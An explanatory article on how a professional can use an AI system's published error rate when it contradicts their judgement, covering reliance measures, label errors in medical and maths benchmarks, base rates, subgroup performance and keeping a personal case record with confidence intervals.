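# Calibrated trust in AI advice: using a known error rate when the AI disagrees with you

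## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

A radiologist sees nothing wrong on a CT scan of a patient's head, but an AI system flags a bleed on the same scan. The system has a published error rate of about 10% of scans, and the radiologist has to sign a report. Calibrated trust in AI advice is the skill of using that error rate to decide how much to revise a judgement the AI disagrees with, and when to keep it. Most of the research comes from medicine, but a judge with a risk score or a forecaster with a model's prediction faces much the same decision.

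Any AI system worth consulting will produce disagreements like this one. Suppose that, in the same 100 yes-or-no cases, an AI is right in 90 and an expert in 80. If the AI never contradicted the expert, it would make the same 20 mistakes, so to be right in ten more cases it has to give a different answer in at least ten. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents these unavoidable disagreements as one reason why doctors make uneven use of good algorithms. Doctors do not know what to do with output that conflicts with what they already believe, even when it would lead them to the right answer.

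The pair is invented, but some real comparisons come close to it. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis of emergency internal medicine diseases* compared five language models with 15 junior physicians on the records of 154 emergency patients at a Chinese hospital. The best model named the main diagnosis correctly in 90.0% of cases and the physicians in 77.5%. A harder test compared an OpenAI model from 2024 with two experienced attending physicians on real cases from a Boston emergency department. The graders did not know which diagnoses came from the model. The study appeared in *Science* in spring 2026, and Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases for the AI and 55% for physicians. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley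 and colleagues, 2024), has slightly different figures but breaks them down by stage. The model led the better of the two physicians by 11 points at triage, when little information was available, and by 4 points at admission. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, one of the senior researchers cautions that the model worked from text alone, while doctors also listen to patients and look at images.

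Forecasting has reached a similar point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. However, the human baseline dates from 2024 and grows less reliable with age.

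An accurate adviser does not automatically make the person it advises accurate. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians, half of whom had access to GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression or prompted the model badly, but the trial did not test either explanation.

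### How often each of them is right

Accuracy is the share of cases that a person or system gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. The invented AI has an accuracy of 90% and an error rate of 10%; the expert has 80% and 20%. Both measures depend on a reference standard (often called the gold standard), which is the set of answers that evaluators treat as correct. Some of those answers can be wrong.

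For a question such as "is there a bleed?", a single error rate lumps together missed bleeds and false alarms. Suppose that 20 of the 100 scans show a bleed. That share, 20%, is the base rate: how common the condition is among the cases under judgement. The pair's results might then look like this:

| | Bleeds found (of 20) | Healthy scans cleared (of 80) | Right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 18 | 72 | 90 |
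| Expert | 14 | 66 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that a reader detects, here 18 of 20 or 90% for the AI and 70% for the expert. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that a reader clears, here 90% for the AI and 82.5% for the expert. A different AI that found only 10 of the 20 bleeds but cleared all 80 healthy scans would have the same 10% error rate. Relying on it alone in an emergency department would be dangerous because it misses half the bleeds, but a radiologist would have strong reason to believe it when it flagged one, since it never raised a false alarm.

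Many systems also attach a confidence to each answer. Calibration is how well those confidences match the results. A calibrated system is right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence. An accurate system can still be poorly calibrated. If the invented AI attached 99% confidence to every answer, it would be badly overconfident but still right more often than the expert. With 90% on every answer it would be perfectly calibrated, but the confidences wouldn't help identify the ten wrong answers.

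### What people do with the advice

Reliance means acting on the AI's advice, and it can be observed only when the AI contradicts the user's first judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that the user chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the user's own.

Suppose the invented pair disagree in 26 of the 100 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those and the expert in 8. The expert switches to the AI's answer 15 times, a reliance of 15/26, or 58%. Twelve of the switches correct a mistake. The other three are over-reliance, where the expert gives up a correct judgement for wrong advice. In the remaining 11 disagreements the expert overrides the AI, meaning they decide against its recommendation. Five of these overrides are right, and six are under-reliance, where the expert keeps a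 wrong judgement against correct advice. Including the 72 cases that both had right from the start, the expert finishes with 89 correct answers, nine more than working alone and one fewer than copying the AI every time.

To measure any of this, researchers must record the participant's first judgement before the advice arrives. In the standard experiment, the participant therefore answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this design the judge-adviser system, and it dates back to Sniezek and Buckley in 1995.

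Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, ran this experiment with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, who answered 16 questions each. The adviser was CORA, a language model that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them with its answer. With its advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when only CORA was right, and kept their own 64.6% of the time when only they were right. The paper's counts also imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians, like the invented expert, gained a great deal from the advice but would have gained more by always copying it.

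Guo and colleagues object to this case-by-case scoring because over-reliance and under-reliance, as usually defined, can only be counted in hindsight. An expert who followed the AI in all 26 disagreements would commit eight acts of over-reliance and finish with 90 correct answers, the best possible result for someone who can't tell when the AI is wrong. The usual definitions had also led researchers into contradictions. Teams of humans and AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, but by the tallies, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much.

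Their alternative compares the person with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. Someone who follows the AI more often than this benchmark over-relies, and someone who follows it less often under-relies. By that standard the invented expert, at 58%, under-relies, assuming nothing in the cases favours one answer over the other. The framework then divides the lost accuracy into the part lost by following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the part lost by following it in the wrong cases. An error rate can help with the overall level, but picking the right cases takes information about each case. The simple tallies are still a good way to describe what happened in an experiment, but a poor way to judge the person who made the decisions.

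When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone guesses from a photograph that a person weighs 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163, and settles on 152. The guess has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.45. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means the participant adopted it completely. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that with advice from one randomly chosen person, the best general policy is to average the two answers, a weight of 0.5. People usually move only 30–35% of the way, which makes their answers less accurate than averaging would.

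### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

A doctor can trust a system and not use it, or use it without much trust. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on systems including autopilots and industrial controllers, Lee and See (2004) describe trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about a machine. That attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or decide that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also matter. A questionnaire about how much radiologists trust an AI is therefore weak evidence of what they will do when it flags a bleed they cannot see.

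People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See use the established terms misuse and disuse for these failures of reliance. The attitudes behind them are overtrust, which is more trust than the system's capabilities justify, and distrust, which is less. Calibrated trust matches those capabilities. It describes the user, whereas the calibration of a stated confidence describes the AI.

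A person's trust can be right on average but still vary too little with how accurate each system is. Lee and See call this poor resolution. For example, someone might trust a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Trust can also be more or less specific. A radiologist might reasonably trust a piece of software on bleeds but doubt it on fractures.

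Raising trust in AI advice leads people to accept more wrong advice as well as more correct advice, so low trust isn't the only problem. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When the physicians saw no support, they adopted 34.0% of the correct advice that contradicted them; when they saw support, they adopted 76.9%. But their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92.0% to 34.8%. CORA was right far more often when its citations supported its answer, yet physicians who saw support still gave up correct answers for wrong ones. The drop in resistance is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The figures compare the physicians' own ratings rather than randomly assigned conditions, and the ones for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions.

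### Where the research comes from

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before anyone called the formulas AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which asked whether an expert's informal judgement or a statistical rule makes better predictions about people. About 20 studies had compared the two by then. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the statistical rule did as well or better in every one. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, school records, personality inventories and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude score and the school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

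Grove and Meehl also report a later count of 136 studies, where a gap such as 50% versus 60% correct was enough to class one side as more accurate. The rule was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. In most of these studies, the experts had more information than the rule did.

Recht (2025) accepts this record in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* and explains why it is less surprising than it looks. Meehl's question covers only problems with a few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and it compares experts and rules by their average scores. If the future resembles the past, a rule built to maximise the average score will be very hard to beat on that score. Meehl acknowledged that an expert may notice an unusual, decisive fact about a single case, such as a broken leg, that the rule cannot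 take into account.

Those studies compared experts with formulas. Researchers later studied what people do when they can choose a formula's answer over their own, and the two best-known findings seem at first to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast how well real business students had done, and chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine a cash bonus. Those who had first seen how the model performed on 15 practice cases chose it less often than those who had never seen it perform, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both perform had seen the model do better. Participants lost confidence in the model over fairly small errors but mostly forgave larger ones in people.

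Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. Participants received identical advice about a stranger's weight, and the average weight of advice was 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. This is compatible with Dietvorst's result because the experiments tested different situations. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and were choosing between it and a human forecaster, usually themselves. Logg's participants had seen no failures, and the experiment compared two outside advisers. When Logg and colleagues made participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for algorithms weakened.

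The radiologist is closer to Dietvorst's participants, having already formed a judgement and, after some months with the software, seen it make mistakes. Expertise may make people discount the advice further. In Logg's last experiment, professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

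## What a published error rate does and does not tell the user

The radiologist with the flagged scan knows that the AI is wrong on about 10% of scans. Testers produced that figure by running one version of the software on one collection of scans, comparing its answers with a reference standard and averaging the results. Anyone who wants to apply the figure to the next patient should first ask what standard the testers used, then which cases they included, then which version they tested, and finally what they averaged over. The standard comes first because an error in it distorts every figure computed from it.

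### Measured against what standard?

Suppose 5% of the reference answers in a yes-or-no test are wrong. A perfect AI then scores 95%, because it disagrees with the wrong ones. An imperfect AI also loses a point when it is right and the reference answer is wrong, but it gains an undeserved point when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

If the two sets of errors are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to slip on the cases where the standard is wrong, then

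measured accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

where a is the AI's true accuracy and r is the share of reference answers that are right. The first term covers cases where both are right, the second cases where both are wrong. With r = 0.95 and a measured accuracy of 0.90, the equation becomes 0.90 = 0.05 + 0.90a, so a is 94.4%. The invented AI's true error rate would be 5.6%, little more than half the published 10%.

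The AI's true score depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of those in the reference standard. Suppose 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong, and the AI shares x of those errors. It agrees with the standard on 90 cases, of which 90 − x are correct. It is also right on the 5 − x flawed cases where it contradicts the standard, so its true score is 95 − 2x. The same calculation for the expert, measured at 80%, gives 85 − 2x, where x is the number of reference errors the expert shares.

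| Errors of the standard that the reader shares | AI, measured at 90% | Expert, measured at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 95% | 85% |
| As many as chance would produce | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| All five | 85% | 75% |

A published error rate of 10% is thus compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 15%. The AI's measured ten-point lead over the expert is even less certain. If the AI shares all five errors in the reference answers and the expert shares none, each is right in 85 cases and there is no true lead. If the expert shares all five and the AI none, the true lead is 20 points. A very high score on such a test is also a reason for suspicion, because an AI that scores 98% contradicts only two reference answers and must therefore share at least three of the five errors.

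Wrong reference answers can lower an AI's measured sensitivity much more than its measured accuracy. Suppose the 100 scans include 20 real bleeds, and all five wrong reference answers are healthy scans labelled as bleeds. A perfect AI would flag only 20 of the 25 scans labelled as bleeds, so its published sensitivity would be 80%, although its accuracy would be 95%. The effect can be larger for rarer conditions. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 cases in which a language model extracts the reference labels from radiology reports. When 10% of patients had the condition and the labelling model wrongly marked 10% of the healthy ones as ill, the labels contained 1,000 real positives and 900 false ones. The measured sensitivity of a perfect diagnostic AI fell to about 53%, while its specificity hardly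 changed. A low published sensitivity for a rare condition may therefore be due to errors in the labels rather than cases the AI missed.

### Labels the AI has learned from

An AI's position in the range between 85% and 95% depends largely on its training. Developers often take one labelled dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest. Labelling mistakes are hard for an AI to learn if they are random, but easier if they follow a pattern. An AI that learns the pattern will repeat those mistakes in the test, where they are scored as correct because the test labels contain them too.

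Public collections of chest X-rays contain many labelling mistakes that follow a pattern. Software extracts most of the labels from radiologists' written reports, and it handles negation badly. For example, one report in the MIMIC-CXR collection from Boston concludes that there is "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the software labelled the image as pneumonia. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two board-certified radiologists each checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in each collection. At least one of them rejected the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and in 64 of those the original report supported the radiologist. These are not error rates for the whole collections, because the sample had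 equal numbers from six categories. Still, an AI tested only against such labels could have almost any true accuracy.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the effect of training on bad labels, using a medical benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with an answer key). In this benchmark, MedCalc-Bench, a language model reads a patient's notes and computes a medical score, such as one that estimates stroke risk. GPT-4 had helped produce the answer key by pulling the relevant facts out of each note for a script to add up. Five copies of a newer model separately recomputed the answers without seeing the old ones, and a new answer generally counted only if four copies agreed. Of the 1,047 test questions, 220 received an answer more than 5% away from the old one and another 66 turned out to have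 no computable answer, so at least 27% of the labels were doubtful. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another the script counted part of a coma score twice.

Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of a small language model, rewarding one for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new. They tested both on 50 disputed questions that physicians had answered themselves. Both copies started at 28%. Training on the new labels raised the score to 51.9%, and training on the old labels raised it to 38.4%, a gap of 13.5 points. On a wider set of 887 questions, measured against the new labels, the gap was 8.7 points. The 13.5-point gap shows the effect at its strongest, because the 50 questions came from those where the two sets of labels differed most.

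### Answer keys that hide ability

MedCalc-Bench also shows the opposite distortion. Four leading models of early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on those 887 questions against the old key, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new one. The two keys differ on 286 of the questions, so a model that gave the new answer every time would have scored about 68% by the old key. The models' old scores were close to that, so most of their apparent error rate of 30% or more came from errors in the key.

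The improved scores also need some caution, because the new key is largely the work of an AI. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, five copies of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way, and if the models under test misread it too, their scores on the new key will be too high. The physicians' answers offer some reassurance, since they matched the new label on 74% of the 50 disputed questions and the old one on 20%, but only one physician answered each question.

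Human experts also write answer keys with errors. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a benchmark of original problems by expert mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42%; the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. According to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026), Epoch said that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. This is what one would expect if the errors in the old key had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

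Correcting faulty test questions can change how models rank. Stanford AI Lab researchers report that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the corrections and second afterwards. Grading can also be wrong when the answer key is right. When the researchers reviewed 100 GSM8K questions as graded by one public leaderboard, they found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the automatic grader. A typical grader error is to reject "$4.00" when the key has "4".

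Whether the published error rate is too high or too low depends on the kind of test. When the answer is a number or a formula, an AI will rarely match a wrong answer in the key by accident, so errors in the key mostly make the AI look worse than it is. A yes-or-no test scored against labels from the AI's own training data is more likely to make it look better than it is.

### When the experts disagree

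Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, found that the apparent benefit of an AI adviser came mostly from cases where the reference answer was doubtful but not wrong. In their study, 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. Each student did the task once with an AI and once without, at least four weeks apart, and about half had the AI first. The AI session followed the judge-adviser design, and the AI's answer came with a confidence score and a heat map. The AI was trained on labels from a public repository. The researchers chose the images so that it matched those labels in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, because they wanted it to be believable but often wrong.

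Measured against the repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002). A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same images without seeing the labels, using a standard scale on which 0 means no osteoarthritis, 1 means doubtful, and 2 to 4 mean osteoarthritis. After discussing their disagreements, they graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful. On the other 27, the students were right 78.4% of the time without the AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178).

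Of the 27 clear images, 21 showed osteoarthritis, so a student who said yes every time would have scored 77.8%. The higher percentages therefore do not mean that the students were better than previously thought. The AI also scored 77.8%, compared with 70% when graded by the repository's labels.

Most of the original gain came from the 23 doubtful images. By the repository's labels, after seeing the AI's answer on those images, students corrected 116 wrong answers and changed 26 right ones to wrong ones. On the 27 clear images, they corrected 68 and made 33 wrong. So the AI helped most on images where the panel could not say what the right answer was, by moving students towards the repository's label. The gain disappeared when the researchers put the doubtful images back and counted them all as healthy. Counting them all as osteoarthritis left a small gain that was not significant.

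None of this makes the AI useless, or the new standard the true one. Two secondary tests did find a small benefit on the clear images. The panel's own agreement before discussion was poor, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Dropping the doubtful images was also enough to make the gain non-significant under the old labels, so the choice of images mattered more than the relabelling. Nor did the researchers find the AI copying the repository's mistakes. It sided with the repository on 17 of the 28 images where the panel departed from the old label, and on 18 of the other 22. Training on the same labels makes shared errors more likely, but does not guarantee them. (The researchers had fixed the AI's mix of errors when they picked the images, so their set is a poor place to look for a general tendency.)

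Even the kind of AI error that students wrongly accepted depended on how the doubtful images were counted. When those images were left out, every case of over-reliance involved accepting the AI's failure to spot osteoarthritis. Counting them as healthy meant that 247 of 354 cases involved accepting a false alarm, although the students' answers had not changed.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* why a test full of contested cases makes strong and weak performers look alike. Suppose three of five experts call an X-ray positive, and the majority view becomes the reference answer. Another equally good expert will match it about 60% of the time, and a coin toss 50%. On 100 cases like that, the expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80%. Where nine out of ten experts agree, the expert's chance of scoring at least 80%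 is 99%, while the coin still gets about half right.

Their data include 500 of the CheXpert X-rays, for which five radiologists set the standard and three others took the test. One task was to say whether the image shows a support device. Google's Gemini 3 did it like this:

| The five radiologists | Images | Accuracy of the other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
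| Split 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The AI looked nearly as good as a radiologist on the contested images but trailed by 26 points on the clear ones. The paper's more striking example is an enlarged heart, where the gap between Gemini 3 and the radiologists on F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right) was only 0.02 overall but 0.35 on images where the five were unanimous. This example is weaker evidence, though, because only about six of those unanimous images showed the condition.

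Elangovan and colleagues propose reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, and a user can ask a vendor for this breakdown. Good performance on the unanimous cases matters most, because a wrong answer there is clearly an error. Results on cases where experts disagree are a poor measure of anyone's skill.

Some disagreements disappear once the question is specific enough to have one right answer. Ye and colleagues found questions that did not specify the day on which to compute the score, even though the patient notes covered several weeks. In other cases, the answer depended on the guideline. To convert high doses of methadone into their morphine equivalent, the older American rule multiplies by 12 and the current one by 4.7.

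That will not work for a cell that is truly borderline. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, considers the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, for which at least 10% of the cells in a bone marrow sample must be abnormal plasma cells. Experienced haematologists classify some cells differently, and a majority vote records each of these as a definite yes or no, which discards the disagreement. One alternative is to keep the spread of opinion as the reference, so that a cell on which three of five experts said yes counts as 60% yes. This preserves the information, but as Elangovan and colleagues point out, it doesn't make a contested set any better at distinguishing experts from novices. Where the experts stay split, testers can at least do what Baltay and colleagues did and publish the result under each way of treating the doubtful cases. If the conclusion depends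 on which way is used, the test has not settled it. When a user and the AI disagree about a borderline case, it is possible that neither is wrong.

### On which cases?

According to Gitau, a good result shows only that the AI "agrees with a particular consensus, averaged over a particular sample". The sample matters because most AI systems are more accurate on some cases than on others. Suppose the invented AI is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. On a test with 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, it gets 76 + 14 = 90 right, an error rate of 10%. In a specialist clinic where half the cases are hard, the same AI is right 82.5% of the time, so its error rate is 17.5%. An expert who consults the AI only when unsure creates a similar shift, because those cases tend to be harder.

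Test sets are often weighted towards easy cases. In the knee X-ray study, for example, the researchers used only images that the repository had graded as clearly healthy or clearly arthritic. They excluded those graded doubtful, which a clinic can't do with its patients.

Moving a model to another hospital can hurt its performance more than a harder mix of cases does. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of image-recognition model on each of four large chest X-ray collections, three American and one Spanish, and tested every model on all four. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Models trained on the Spanish collection scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on unseen images from the same source, and between 0.53 and 0.65 on CheXpert, one of the American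 collections. The scores depended less on the type of model than on which collections it was trained and tested on.

Part of the problem is the threshold, the score above which the software raises a flag. The researchers set it on data from the training hospital and kept it unchanged elsewhere, since hospitals can rarely readjust it. One model had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 76% on data from its training hospital. On MIMIC-CXR its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity 0.1%, so it flagged almost everyone. Sometimes the threshold failed on new data even though the model still ranked the images well. A model trained on CheXpert ranked the Spanish images better than the CheXpert ones, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.82, but cleared only 10% of the negative Spanish images.

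Hospitals also leave traces on their images, such as text markers and scanner effects. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to tell which of the four collections an image came from, and it was almost always right. A diagnostic AI can learn to use these traces instead of signs of disease, and they don't help at other hospitals. The results probably overstate the danger for a commercial product tested at many sites, because these research models were each trained on one collection. Some of the apparent drop in performance may also come from the labels, which were produced by different software in different places. Still, a test at the developer's own hospital is weak evidence about another hospital until somebody checks the AI on local cases.

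Base rates differ between places too, and they change what a flag is worth even if the AI performs exactly as published. The invented AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, so its accuracy is 90% however common bleeds are. Per 1,000 scans, its flags work out as follows:

| Scans with a bleed | Flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
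| 20% | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| 10% | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 108 | 9 | 8% |

In a trauma unit where half the scans show a bleed, nine in ten of the AI's flags are correct. In a clinic that scans people with ordinary headaches, where the figure might be 1%, eleven in twelve flags are false alarms. An all-clear is very reliable in that clinic, since the AI clears 892 of every 1,000 scans and only one of those contains a bleed. Many test sets have a far higher proportion of positive cases than any clinic sees, because testers need enough of them to measure sensitivity. A vendor's claim that 90% of flags are correct may be true of such a test set but far too high for the buyer's clinic, so the radiologist needs the local base rate before weighing a flag against their own reading.

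The expert's accuracy, unlike the AI's, depends on the base rate, because the expert is better at recognizing healthy scans than at finding bleeds. With 70% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, the expert is right on 80% of scans when 20% show a bleed and on about 76% when half do. The AI's lead therefore grows from 10 percentage points to almost 14, even though neither's sensitivity or specificity has changed.

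### For which version?

An error rate applies only to the version of a system that was tested, and for language models that includes the set-up. In the MedCalc-Bench comparison, Ye and colleagues let the models search the web, run code and reason at length. Epoch AI lets a model run Python on each FrontierMath problem and use up to a million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. A doctor who asks the same model the same question with those tools switched off is using a set-up that these tests did not measure.

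The tests have versions as well. Official corrected versions of MedCalc-Bench began to appear in November 2025, but some people kept using the original. Anthropic probably still used the original answer key for the MedCalc-Bench scores it published for its Claude models in January 2026, judging by an attempt by Ye and colleagues to reproduce them. Scores from before and after a correction are not comparable, because the correction alone can make a model appear to improve by 20 points.

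An update can raise an AI's average accuracy while making part of what a user knows about its errors out of date. Suppose a new release raises the invented AI's accuracy from 90% to 92%. Per 100 cases, it may have corrected six old errors and introduced four new ones. A radiologist who has learned over several months where the old version tends to fail will then distrust the new version on some cases it gets right and trust it on some it gets wrong.

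A flawed test can make it hard to tell even whether a new version of a model is better or worse. Elangovan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 3 on the chest X-rays. The older model appeared to be better on the images where the five radiologists split 3–2, but the newer model was better on the unanimous ones. A user who hears that an update has raised or lowered the error rate should ask whether the vendor tested both versions on the same cases and against the same standard. The local check needs repeating after any update that could change the answers.

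### Averaged over what?

An AI can be accurate overall but perform poorly for one group of patients. Of the models Rafferty and Rajan trained, the best performer on CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.85 across all patients and 0.88 for those aged 40 to 64, who made up nearly half the collection. For patients under 40, the AUROC was 0.60, not far above chance, and at the fixed threshold the model correctly identified only 27% of the negative cases. These patients made up 19% of the collection, too few to lower the overall figure much. The exact figure for them is uncertain because the test set probably included fewer than 300 of their images, spread over six categories, but the gap is too wide to ignore.

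Rafferty and Rajan attribute weak results like this one to groups that are scarce in the training data. That explanation generally fits the results, but in one collection where almost a third of the patients were under 40, specificity for them was still only 21%. A group's size in the training data can therefore suggest where the model may perform poorly, but it can't replace results measured on that group.

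An AI that is more accurate than the user overall can be less accurate for a particular subgroup. Suppose that ten of the 100 patients in the invented example are under 40, and that the AI is right on six of them and on 84 of the other 90, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. If the expert is right 80% of the time in both groups, the AI is more accurate for the older patients (about 93% against 80%) but less accurate for the younger ones (60% against 80%). A radiologist looking at a 30-year-old's scan should want the error rate for patients under 40 and the number of cases it is based on.

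The groups that matter aren't always demographic. Gitau points to an aggressive form of myeloma whose cells look unusual, so an AI could do well on typical cells but fail on the patients for whom the diagnosis matters most. Vendors usually break their results down by age and sex, if at all. A user who suspects that the AI does worse on other kinds of cases, such as scans taken after surgery or images from an old machine, will generally have to collect those cases and count the errors.

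## Measuring the AI and oneself on one's own cases

Even if the AI's 10% error rate was measured perfectly, the radiologist also needs to know their own error rate to decide whether to defer to it, and no vendor can supply that. The two rates are comparable only if they come from the same cases and the same reference standard. In the specialist clinic where half the cases were hard, the AI was right 82.5% of the time. An expert who is right 80% of the time in that clinic and compares this with the AI's published 90% will see a gap of ten points, when the real gap is 2.5.

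### Keeping the record

A useful record has four entries for every case: the user's first judgement with a confidence, the AI's answer, the final decision, and the outcome. Three lines from the radiologist's record might look like this:

| First judgement | AI's answer | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed, 70% sure | Bleed | Bleed | Bleed, on a repeat scan |
| No bleed, 95% sure | No bleed | No bleed | No bleed, according to a second reader |
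| Bleed, 60% sure | No bleed | Bleed | No bleed, on a repeat scan |

The radiologist has to write down the first judgement before the AI's answer appears, because it is very hard to work out afterwards what one would have thought without it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, used the same judge-adviser order when they asked participants to predict, with a model's advice, whether one speed dater would want to see another again. After 20 cases, a screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's on those cases. Anyone who keeps the record can calculate the same two numbers.

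The outcome of each case has to come from a source other than the user's final decision. If the signed report counts as the truth, the radiologist is right in every override by definition. A later scan or an operation is a better source, and so is a second reader who doesn't know what the radiologist or the AI concluded. Some cases will stay unclear, and the record should say so instead of forcing a yes or a no. It should also note the AI's version.

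### How many cases it takes

Suppose the record has reached 100 cases and the AI was right in 90. Its long-run accuracy on cases like these could still be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. That range is a 95% confidence interval, which means that the method behind it captures the true figure in about 95% of samples. The method used here is Wilson's, which works reasonably well for small samples. With p as the observed share, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

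[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for the expert's 80 out of 100 runs from 71% to 87%, which overlaps with the AI's. But comparing the two intervals is a poor way to find out who is better, because it ignores that both judged the same cases. They gave the same answer in 74 of the 100, so the AI's ten-point lead comes entirely from the 26 disagreements, where the AI was right in 18.

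Eighteen out of 26 is 69%, with an interval from 50% to about 84%. At the bottom of that range, the AI is no more likely than the expert to be right when they disagree. A fair coin tossed 26 times gives a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8% of the time. So after 100 cases the expert has a decent estimate of the AI's accuracy but only a rough idea of what to do when it disagrees, which was the reason for keeping the record. More cases help slowly, as these intervals show for a pair that keeps performing at the same rates:

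| Cases recorded | AI's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Disagreements | Share of disagreements the AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83–94% | 71–87% | 26 | 50–84% |
| 400 | 87–93% | 76–84% | 104 | 60–77% |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 77–82% | 260 | 63–75% |

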